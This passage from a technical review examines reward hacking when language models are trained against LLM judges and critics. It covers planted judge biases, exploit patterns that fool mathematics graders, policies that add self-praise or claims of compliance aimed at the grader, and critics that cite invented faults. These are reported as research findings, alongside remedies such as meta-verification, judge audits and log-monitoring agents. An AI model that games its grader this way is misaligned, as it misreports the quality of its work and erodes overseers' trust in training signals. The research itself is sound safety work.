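Here *r* is the answer's true quality, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as extra marks for length or flattery, and ε is noise. By their definition, hacking occurs when training raises the average of *B* while the average of *r* stays level or falls. This definition is strict because it excludes a policy that improves slightly but gets most of its extra reward from bias.

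Random errors in a judge's scores slow learning but roughly average out over many answers, whereas a bias repeatedly rewards answers with the feature it favours. Under GRPO, a bias that adds the same amount to every answer in a group is harmless, because it raises the group's mean by that amount too. The policy learns to exploit a bias only when some answers in a group have the favoured feature and others lack it, so it must already produce that feature sometimes.

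### Planting a bias and waiting

Nobody can observe *r* directly, and a real judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a test environment in which they add one known bias to a judge. A clean judge scores each answer against the rubric, a second judge checks the answer for one feature, and the policy's reward is

clean score + α × *b*,

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the main experiments α was 0.5. "Clean" means only that the researchers planted nothing in this judge, which may have biases of its own. In a small check, its scores differed from the researchers' own by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

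In each run, the judge had one of four planted biases: it favored particular words, warm closing phrases, a fixed layout or self-praise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on instruction-following prompts and, separately, on HealthBench.

To date the onset of hacking, they tracked the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers receive the bonus. Onset is the first step at which both measures pass their thresholds. Any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result. In four of the six runs with hacking, all 12 results fell within 14 steps of each other. For the layout bias, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443 because that habit spread gradually.

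| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Warm closings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
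| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

No hacking appeared in the other two settings, warm closings in instruction following and the fixed layout in health. The researchers suggest that these features are so rare in such answers that the policy hardly ever received the bonus.

The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers contain the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 30% of good answers and 20% of bad ones have it, the ratio is (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. Ordinary training for quality also makes the feature more common when the ratio is above 1, and tends to make it less common when the ratio is below 1. Within each task, a lower ratio was associated with a later onset of hacking.

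Six runs are not much evidence, and the repeats make them harder to interpret. The researchers reran two settings, the layout bias in instruction following and the word bias in health, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the layout bias had the higher odds ratio but the later onset. The two tasks may not be comparable. The odds ratio also ignores how common a feature is initially, which probably matters a good deal.

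How quickly a habit spread after onset depended on how easily the policy could produce it. When simply asked, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, regardless of bonus size.

Every hacked policy did worse on its own kind of task than the policy trained without a planted bias. In instruction following, all three also fell below the untrained model's 31.7. In health, only the self-praising policy fell below the untrained model's 42.8. Self-praise, the slowest bias to take hold on both tasks, was also the most damaging. This damage could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising instruction follower scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. The researchers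 suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the planted biases.

### Propensity times false-positive rate

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that judges already have. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems, and a judge compared each answer with a reference answer. Judges of this kind sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as stray symbols, bare assertions of correctness, or an opening that announces some reasoning and then stops. The researchers sorted such answers into 14 patterns and defined

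exposure = propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts the pattern as correct. Multiplying these two rates by each other and by 256, the number of answers per training step, gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

In one run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of about 3.3 per step. A second pattern fooled the judge 90% of the time but appeared in only 0.59% of answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 60, although the second would have looked like the main danger in a test of the judge alone.

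Of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In five of the 12, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The false-positive rate still separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones quite well. In the 24 runs with the four core judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time, and a higher exposure about 97% of the time.

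A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, one scored 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the 97.9% judge in all three runs and the 93.3% judge in only one. Ordinary answers almost never contain the patterns that policies exploit, so testing a judge on ordinary answers provides little evidence of how it will handle those patterns.

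The timing fits the idea that a policy needs a few hundred rewarded examples to learn a habit. The first pattern exploited in each run had collected between 234 and 804 of them, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation started. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns and recorded their predictions before training. In all six, they correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit and the range of steps in which it would start.

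They also blocked one pattern by rule in each of four runs, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of these runs. In two of the four, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy switched to another pattern. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result for a policy trained against a judge of 3 billion parameters. The policy learned to ramble, repeat itself and ask needless questions. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these habits but led to others. All of these habits worked less well on a much stronger judge, which was too expensive to use in training.

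Exposure predicts the first exploit better than it predicts later ones. Once a pattern fills most of a group, the group's average score approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepts more often can earn a positive advantage. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate, it had switched to the other pattern by step 300. A rare pattern that nearly always fools the judge therefore still deserves attention in a long training run.

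### Why hard prompts matter

Under GRPO, the effect of a false acceptance depends on how the other answers to the same prompt fare. Suppose the judge gives 1 to a share *q* of eight answers and 0 to the rest. An accepted answer is 1 − *q* above the mean. The sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7), so the advantage of an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

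This is about 2.5 if the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, and about 0.5 if it accepts six. The same false acceptance therefore pushes the policy more than four times as hard when the judge rejects every other answer as when it accepts five others.

Rejections have the same effect. A rejected answer gets about −0.35 in the first group and −1.6 in the second, so training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time is reinforced if the judge accepts 20% of ordinary answers, but discouraged if it accepts 65%.

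Those percentages are close to what Lyu and colleagues observed. They classed a problem as hard if the untrained policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The two sets also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

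This is awkward for critique-based training, because written feedback can help most on hard problems. If a judge turns that feedback into a score, a single mistaken acceptance also does the most harm on those problems.

### Exploits that nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues had to teach their policy the patterns before it could exploit them. Of 174,760 answers from the original model, only 19 fitted any of the 14 patterns. The policy first went through a short round of fine-tuning, in which planted examples made up about a quarter of the data for the main runs and 3% to 3.8% for the two-pattern runs. The three control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which available pattern a policy will exploit first, but much weaker evidence about how often a pattern will appear without planted examples.

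In other work, policies have found exploits without help. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a training run that collapsed when the policy started writing short openings with no reasoning after them, which a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. On three of five random seeds, the share of answers it passed rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that was correct stayed near 24%. On the other two seeds, the pass rate fell slightly. Whether a policy finds a flaw evidently depends heavily on chance. Neither experiment measured exposure beforehand, so it is unknown whether exposure would have predicted which flaw the policy exploited.

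### Text written for the judge

Sometimes a policy still attempts the task but adds a message to the grader. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on training models to follow complicated instructions, the policy began on its own to add sentences declaring that its response was perfect or had followed every instruction. The researchers trained a better judge on experts' verdicts, which raised F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, which required answers to contain no odd material, such as long self-evaluations, and not to break off at the end. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments.

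Adding two criteria did little for Ryu and colleagues' medical policy. It worked in *AdvancedIF*, probably because answers received a reward of 1 only if they met every criterion, so an answer could lose the whole reward for a single boast.

In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a larger model that could see the rubric wrote example answers to science questions, and a smaller model learned to imitate them before training on rubric scores. After 600 steps of training on those scores, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the smaller model's answers for references to the rubric or claims that the answer was correct or complete. One answer to a physics problem included statements that it derived the required distribution, ran to at least 7,000 words and met the rubric. The judge gave it full marks and gave 0.648 to another model's answer, which contained actual formulas.

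The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers, give no credit for such claims alone, and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Checking the quotations accounted for only about 0.02 of the drop, so the judge could recognise most of the empty claims once it was told to look for them.

The comparison policy had learned by distillation, in which the larger model assessed each word of the smaller model's own answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its score fell from 0.894 to 0.889. The fall had to be small because unflagged answers kept their old scores. When a different judge graded every answer to a separate set of questions under similar instructions, the distilled policies led by only 0.735 to 0.682 at 3 billion parameters and 0.829 to 0.815 at 7 billion. The policies clearly differed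 in how often they made such claims, but much less clearly in quality.

The self-praise probably began in the example answers. The larger model was told to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but it may still have praised its own answers. Imitating them would then have made the smaller model more likely to praise its own, much as Lyu and colleagues did on purpose. This may also explain why self-praise became so common here, when it took more than 450 steps to emerge in CHERRL.

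Wang, Shi and colleagues also tried a run in which they told the larger model to write a complete answer and didn't mention maximising a score. Another exploit appeared, in which the policy wrote outlines telling the reader what to explain or discuss. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of answers as such outlines, though the rule can also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

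By step 600 of the science experiment, the judge gave full marks to all eight answers in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric score could no longer move the policy back towards real answers.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, wrote rules against this kind of text into its training. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model ranks pairs of its own answers to open-ended tasks against several rubrics. One rubric, intended to eliminate reward hacking, forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question. It also forbids any explanation of why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. A separate check on instruction-following tasks looks for false claims of compliance.

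The rules also penalise disclaimers and hedges, including plain warnings that the answer may be wrong. Moonshot acknowledges in the same report that the model may therefore overstate its certainty where the evidence is mixed. Boasts and honest doubts are both remarks by the policy about its own answer, so a rule broad enough to stop boasts can easily penalise doubts too. In terms of the decomposition, Moonshot reduced a bias towards self-praise but may have added one towards confidence.

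### Detection during and before training

Yang and colleagues also used their stronger second judge to watch for exploitation. Every 20 steps, they measured the gap between its scores and the training judge's on a separate set of prompts, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marked as passed. This method doesn't require guessing what the policy will exploit, but it misses errors that both judges make. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, answers that had come to fool one judge also fooled another. On one seed, the second judge's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62%.

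Training logs are a cheaper source of evidence. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from different stages of training, guesses at a shortcut, and then narrows down when it began. The agent found the hacking in all six of their runs, at a cost of about five cents a run. The better of its two versions misjudged the starting point by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined a few answers at a time, without comparing stages, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A friendly closing, for example, looks normal in a single answer, and the problem shows only when nearly every answer has one.

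That result is promising, but the test was fairly easy. Each run had one planted bias that left visible traces, and the agent worked from complete logs after training, so it did not have to detect hacking while training was under way. All six runs contained hacking, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The agent's explanations were less reliable than its dates. One version dated the self-praise run in health to within a step but described the problem as a formatting template.

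Auditing the judge before training, as Lyu and colleagues propose, can prevent some of the damage. They tested each judge on 471 problems and drew 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of the number one training run produces. A developer could use the results to choose another judge, or to remove examples that teach the policy a dangerous pattern. Choosing a newer judge isn't enough. One 2026 model with 35 billion parameters rejected nearly every pattern but accepted one meaningless answer on 84.7% of problems. Another from the same year, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

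The main weakness of such an audit is that it covers only the patterns on its list. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known patterns on one small policy, using problems with whole-number answers, where a simple program can recognise an answer given without any working. Self-praise mixed into a reasonable essay is harder to count, and a larger policy may discover a pattern that nobody listed. Known correct answers can help against unlisted flaws. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was rewarded based on a model's answers to questions about the policy's solutions, and it eventually lost much of its accuracy while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse, although this requires some prompts with known correct answers.

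## Critics rewarded for the right verdict that give wrong reasons

The judges in those experiments stayed fixed while a policy learned to exploit them. Developers also train judges and critics, and the reward usually depends on something easier to check than the critique itself, such as the final verdict or the number of known faults the critique mentions.

### Full reward for an invented fault

A flawed proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even might read: "Let both numbers be 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2, which is even." The proof uses the same k for both numbers, so it covers only pairs of equal numbers, and a strict marker would give it 0. One critic might give it 0 but falsely claim that 4k + 2 is sometimes odd. Another might identify the real gap but treat it as minor and give the proof 0.5.

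Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a critic of proofs with a reward that favours the false complaint. Mathematicians scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The critic listed the faults it found and then gave its own score. Provided the critique had the required layout, its reward was

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

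where *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ is the critic's. The false complaint earns 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, and the true one earns 1 − |0.5 − 0| = 0.5. If GRPO had sampled only these two critiques, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make the false complaint more likely.

A critic that invents a fatal fault in a correct proof loses the whole reward, but one that gives a flawed proof 0 earns the full reward of 1 whether the fault it cites is real or invented. On flawed proofs, the reward therefore neither favours nor penalises invented faults. A critic could still start inventing them if noticing that a proof is bad is easier than explaining why.

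Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found some evidence of a gap between models' ability to judge flaws and their ability to explain them. They fine-tuned OpenAI models to summarise passages, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write critiques. They then chose between two summaries from the same model, using either the model's own estimate of which was more likely to have a flaw or its critiques, which people rated for validity and severity. Using the model's estimate led to better choices, and the difference stayed about the same as models grew. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques.

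The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but it was reversed on addition problems and a reading-comprehension test. In summarisation, part of the gap may come from cues other than faults in the summary. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries often have flaws. A critic rewarded only for its verdict can use a cue like this and then attach any plausible complaint.

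### Checking the faults as well as the score

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults in a critique exist and whether they justify its verdict. Mathematicians scored a set of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. The critic's reward then became

format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × meta-verifier's score.

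If the meta-verifier gives the false complaint about 4k + 2 a score of 0, that complaint's reward falls from 1 to 0. Even if the meta-verifier halves the true complaint's reward for treating a serious gap as minor, that reward is still 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so training now favours the true complaint.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality score of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores it gave to proofs were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier produced both quality scores, and the critic had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's score. The average would also have risen if the critic had learned to write false complaints that the meta-verifier accepts. A cleaner test would have mathematicians score analyses from before and after the change.

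The mathematicians' scores are what ultimately hold the meta-verifier to the truth, and their role shrank as training went on. In the last two rounds, models also took over the job of scoring new proofs:

1. The critic analyses each proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, several rounds of meta-verification vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses survive the vote, the proof gets that lowest score.
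4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a fault is easier than finding one, and that repeated analyses are more likely to catch real faults. Both claims are plausible, but repetition does not help with a fault that the critic always misses, and the procedure would label a proof with such a fault as perfect. The finished critic also does the meta-verification itself, so the two roles probably share some blind spots.

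Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Mathematicians also marked the final system's proofs, which fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. On problems that it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the genuine faults in its own proofs. These results are good evidence that the critic's verdicts stayed sound, and some evidence that its reasons stayed sound too.

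The policy that wrote the proofs had a similar problem. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the proof 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. A policy that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof is worthless, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

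### When there are only two verdicts

The test is even weaker for generative reward models that compare two answers, because random guessing gets the verdict right half the time. In their paper on learning from human critiques, Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge states that both are factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. A person also preferred the first, but because the second contains historical errors. Under the usual verdict-only reward, which the paper also describes, the judge would earn full reward for a critique that contains a false statement.

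Wang and colleagues compared critiques from several model judges with people's critiques of the same answers. They report that 20% to 30% of correct preferences came with flawed critiques. The share was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but two judges were above that range, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.6% and a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters at 44.2%. They count a critique as flawed if it is false, or true but trivial, so the share with false statements must be lower.

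*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in newer models. It compared each judge's reasons with a reference explanation of why one answer in a pair was better, and calculated the share of correct verdicts whose reasons missed the point of the reference. On HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, that share was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 37.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments.

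They also trained judges with two different rewards. The verdict-only reward was 1 for a correct preference. The stricter reward was 1 only if the reasons also matched the reference. The table gives the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons on three test sets.

| Judge | Reward in training | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None (untrained) | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
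| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict and reasons | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | None (untrained) | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Verdict-only training made the larger judge's reasons worse on all three sets, while its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. The same training barely changed the smaller judge's reasons. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on the reasons, which allows them to get worse but doesn't force them to.

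A judge's bad reasons may also affect a policy that is never shown them. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy under two judges whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each test set. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, and the untrained Qwen3-14B did so for 40.0%. The policy's reward rose under both judges, but its measured performance collapsed under RRM-32B and kept improving under Qwen3-14B. A judge that prefers a comforting reply because it has bullet points will presumably also favor a worse reply that has them, and a policy can exploit that. However, the experiment compared only one pair of judges, which also differ in size and training, so their reasons may not have caused the gap in performance.

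*R-Align* used a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, both to write the reference explanations, with help from human reviews for HelpSteer3, and to check whether each judge's reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, 5.6%, as expected given that it was checking against its own explanations. They also compared its decisions as a checker with those of human annotators. But a judge trained this way learns to give Gemini's reasons, and loses the reward if it gives a valid reason that Gemini left out. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) similarly extends meta-verification from proofs to preferences by rewarding the judge's reasons.

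### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Wang and colleagues instead used critiques written by people as references. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then asked models to judge each one. Without a reference, GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. When the models could compare a critique's main points with a person's critique of the same answers, agreement rose to 86% and 92%, respectively. The set is tiny, but the weaker model with a human reference did better than the stronger model without one, which is a reason for caution about relying on an untrained model to check critiques unaided.

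Their first reward based on these comparisons was recall, the share of the person's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to make too many points, because each extra point could match one of the person's and none were penalized. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. A critic rewarded for each known fault it mentions would have the same incentive.

Wang and colleagues replaced recall with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where precision is the share of the judge's points that match the person's. They gave a bonus only when F1 exceeded 0.5 and the verdict was correct. Suppose the person made three points. A judge that lists twelve points, including all three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4 and it earns no bonus. A judge that lists three points and matches two has an F1 of 0.67 and earns the bonus if its verdict is correct.

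In long training runs, the judge learned to exploit this too by repeating identical points, and the bonus rose while verdicts got worse. The bonus probably rose because the comparison model counted each repetition as another match. If a judge makes eight points and two match, its precision is 0.25. If it makes each matching point ten times, 20 of its 26 points match and its precision appears to be 0.77. Wang and colleagues then instructed the comparison model to check for repeated arguments first.

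The paper reports that the judge's accuracy averaged 64.8% across seven benchmarks, against 61.6% for the same training without the bonus. But the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is about two points rather than the three reported. The effect on policies looks larger. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy under each judge, other models preferred answers from the policy whose judge had learned from human critiques 52% of the time and those from the policy with the verdict-only judge 39% of the time, with the rest tied. The critiques also seem to have improved. A separate model that revised code using only the judge's critiques passed 87.2% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only judge.

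Human critiques are expensive, so most training examples lack them. Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus for those examples. When they left this model unchanged, it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training. It stayed accurate when they kept updating it on the examples with human critiques.

*EnGRICH* uses human critiques in a more detailed way. One model learns from them to list the key points that a critique of a given pair should make, and another labels each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* misstated points, the score is

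2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*),

so misstating a point costs more than leaving it out. The judge receives this score as a bonus only if its verdict is correct. The method beat Wang and colleagues' on all seven benchmarks in the tests, although such benchmarks mostly measure verdicts.

The formula counts only points on the list, so a judge could add any number of invented faults unrelated to those points without lowering its score. This seems to allow the same flood of points that Wang and colleagues had to stop. The checking also depends on a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, which supplied both the reference lists and the labels used to train the checker. Its errors pass into the checker, and the human critiques can correct them only where Qwen3.7-Max interpreted those critiques correctly.

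### Paying the critic when the revision succeeds

A developer can avoid judging the critique itself by giving it to a policy and testing the revised answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for code with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a program and writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict. A fixed policy then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Before this training, the critic learned to imitate critiques written by a model that had been given the test results.

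The policy solved 7.9% of a set of hard competition problems unaided. One round of revision raised this to 8.4% with an untrained critic and 11.8% with the trained one, and three rounds with the trained critic raised it to 15.2%. Running the code against tests is more reliable than asking another model for its opinion, but it checks the critique only indirectly, because a policy with a second attempt may fix a bug despite a false complaint or fail to fix one that the critique correctly identified. GRPO compares several critiques of the same program, which removes the general benefit of a second attempt, but each critique's reward still depends a good deal on luck.

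Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, reduce the role of luck by sampling several revisions for each critique. The critique's score is the share of revisions that are correct, minus 1 if hand-written rules detect a hallucinated claim. If six of ten revisions are correct, the critique scores 0.6, or −0.4 if the rules flag it. A flagged critique therefore cannot score above 0, but the rules can catch only the kinds of false claim that their writers thought of.

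Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a more systematic problem, which is that revision rewards leave the critic's verdict poorly trained. They tried three rewards on school mathematics problems:

- **Success:** 1 if the revised answer is correct, and 0 if not.
- **Improvement:** the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original.
- **Correction:** 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

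The first two rewards made critics too conservative, so they rarely spoiled correct answers but often left wrong ones unchanged. This similarity is expected, because the improvement reward only subtracts the correctness of the original answer, which the critic cannot change. The correction reward made critics too aggressive. Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

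A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the policy fixes 10% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones when the critic calls them wrong, and leaves answers alone when the critic approves them. If an answer is right with probability *p*, calling it wrong has an expected gain of 0.1(1 − *p*). Under the success reward, the expected loss is 0.2*p*, so calling the answer wrong raises the expected reward only if *p* is below 0.33. Under the correction reward, an answer that was already right earns only 0.2, so the expected loss falls to 0.04*p* and the threshold rises to 0.71. A critic that simply reported the more likely verdict would have a threshold of 0.5.

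CTRL's results fit this explanation. When its critic learned to imitate critiques based on test results, its F1 score for telling working programs from faulty ones rose from 61.2% to 68.6%. Training on revisions then raised the score only to 69.1%.

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. They first reward the critic only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. They then reward successful revisions, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. With a 3-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, the critic's verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for CTRL's method. Accuracy after revision was only modestly higher, at 48.6% compared with 46.1%.

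An answer key checks both stages, so neither relies on models to check one another. But the first stage is close to the reward that Shao and colleagues had to repair. When an answer is wrong, the critic can earn the verdict reward by citing an invented fault, and can also earn the revision reward if the policy happens to find the real error. *RLAC*, which trained a policy and critic against each other, avoided this by having a validator check the specific fault that the critic named.

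### CriticGPT and planted bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tried to reward the critique itself. Building on work by Saunders and colleagues, they trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to help OpenAI's contractors find bugs in code that ChatGPT wrote. Its critiques quote parts of the code and comment on each.

Raters often could not tell a true complaint from a false one. McAleese and colleagues partly solved this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

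Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how good it was overall. A reward model was trained to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to score highly with it.

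Here the rater knows at least one real bug, so a critic gains little by condemning the code for the wrong reason. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a reference bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But a planted bug mainly helps the rater check recall, and doesn't help much in judging whether the critique's other complaints are true. Contractors also tended to overrate critiques that were based on their own descriptions of the bugs.

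CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more nitpicks than people did.

These two results are connected. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to contain an invented one. To control this trade-off between recall and precision, they developed Force Sampling Beam Search. The search makes the critic quote a section of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. This produces 28 candidate critiques,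 and the search chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted sections.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.5, while another has five comments and a score of 0.9. With a modifier of 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.4. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one wins by 2.4 to 2.1. A developer can therefore choose between cautious and thorough critiques without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues used a setting that produced about four comments per critique, but did not know which setting would lead to the best policies. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

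Teams of people and critics improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's critiques, theirs were no more comprehensive but had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, so the people contributed mainly by removing false complaints.

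McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

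CriticGPT helped people find problems, but the difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those may have been worse than average. These answers also had no planted bugs to check the complaints against, so some reviewers may have accepted false ones.

McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic may remove some human biases from the labels and introduce new ones, and that new consistent biases could make RLHF worse. For example, a critic that objects to one harmless coding habit would push thousands of labels in the same direction, and a policy would learn that error as it learns any other bias in a judge. McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better policies, but because of the cost, they did not test this by training policies on the assisted labels.

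### Where deployed code reviewers set the trade-off

Companies now run critics on large amounts of real code, and a false complaint there wastes a programmer's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI built the reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. They put precision ahead of recall, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth making if

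*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose that a bug would cost an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the fault is a typing error that would cost four minutes, the comment is not worth making even if it is certainly correct. The right level of precision therefore depends on how serious the fault is, and Codex lets users change it with written instructions.

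Giving critics access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code improved both precision and recall. Unlike a new reward, these tools let a critic test a suspicion before reporting it.

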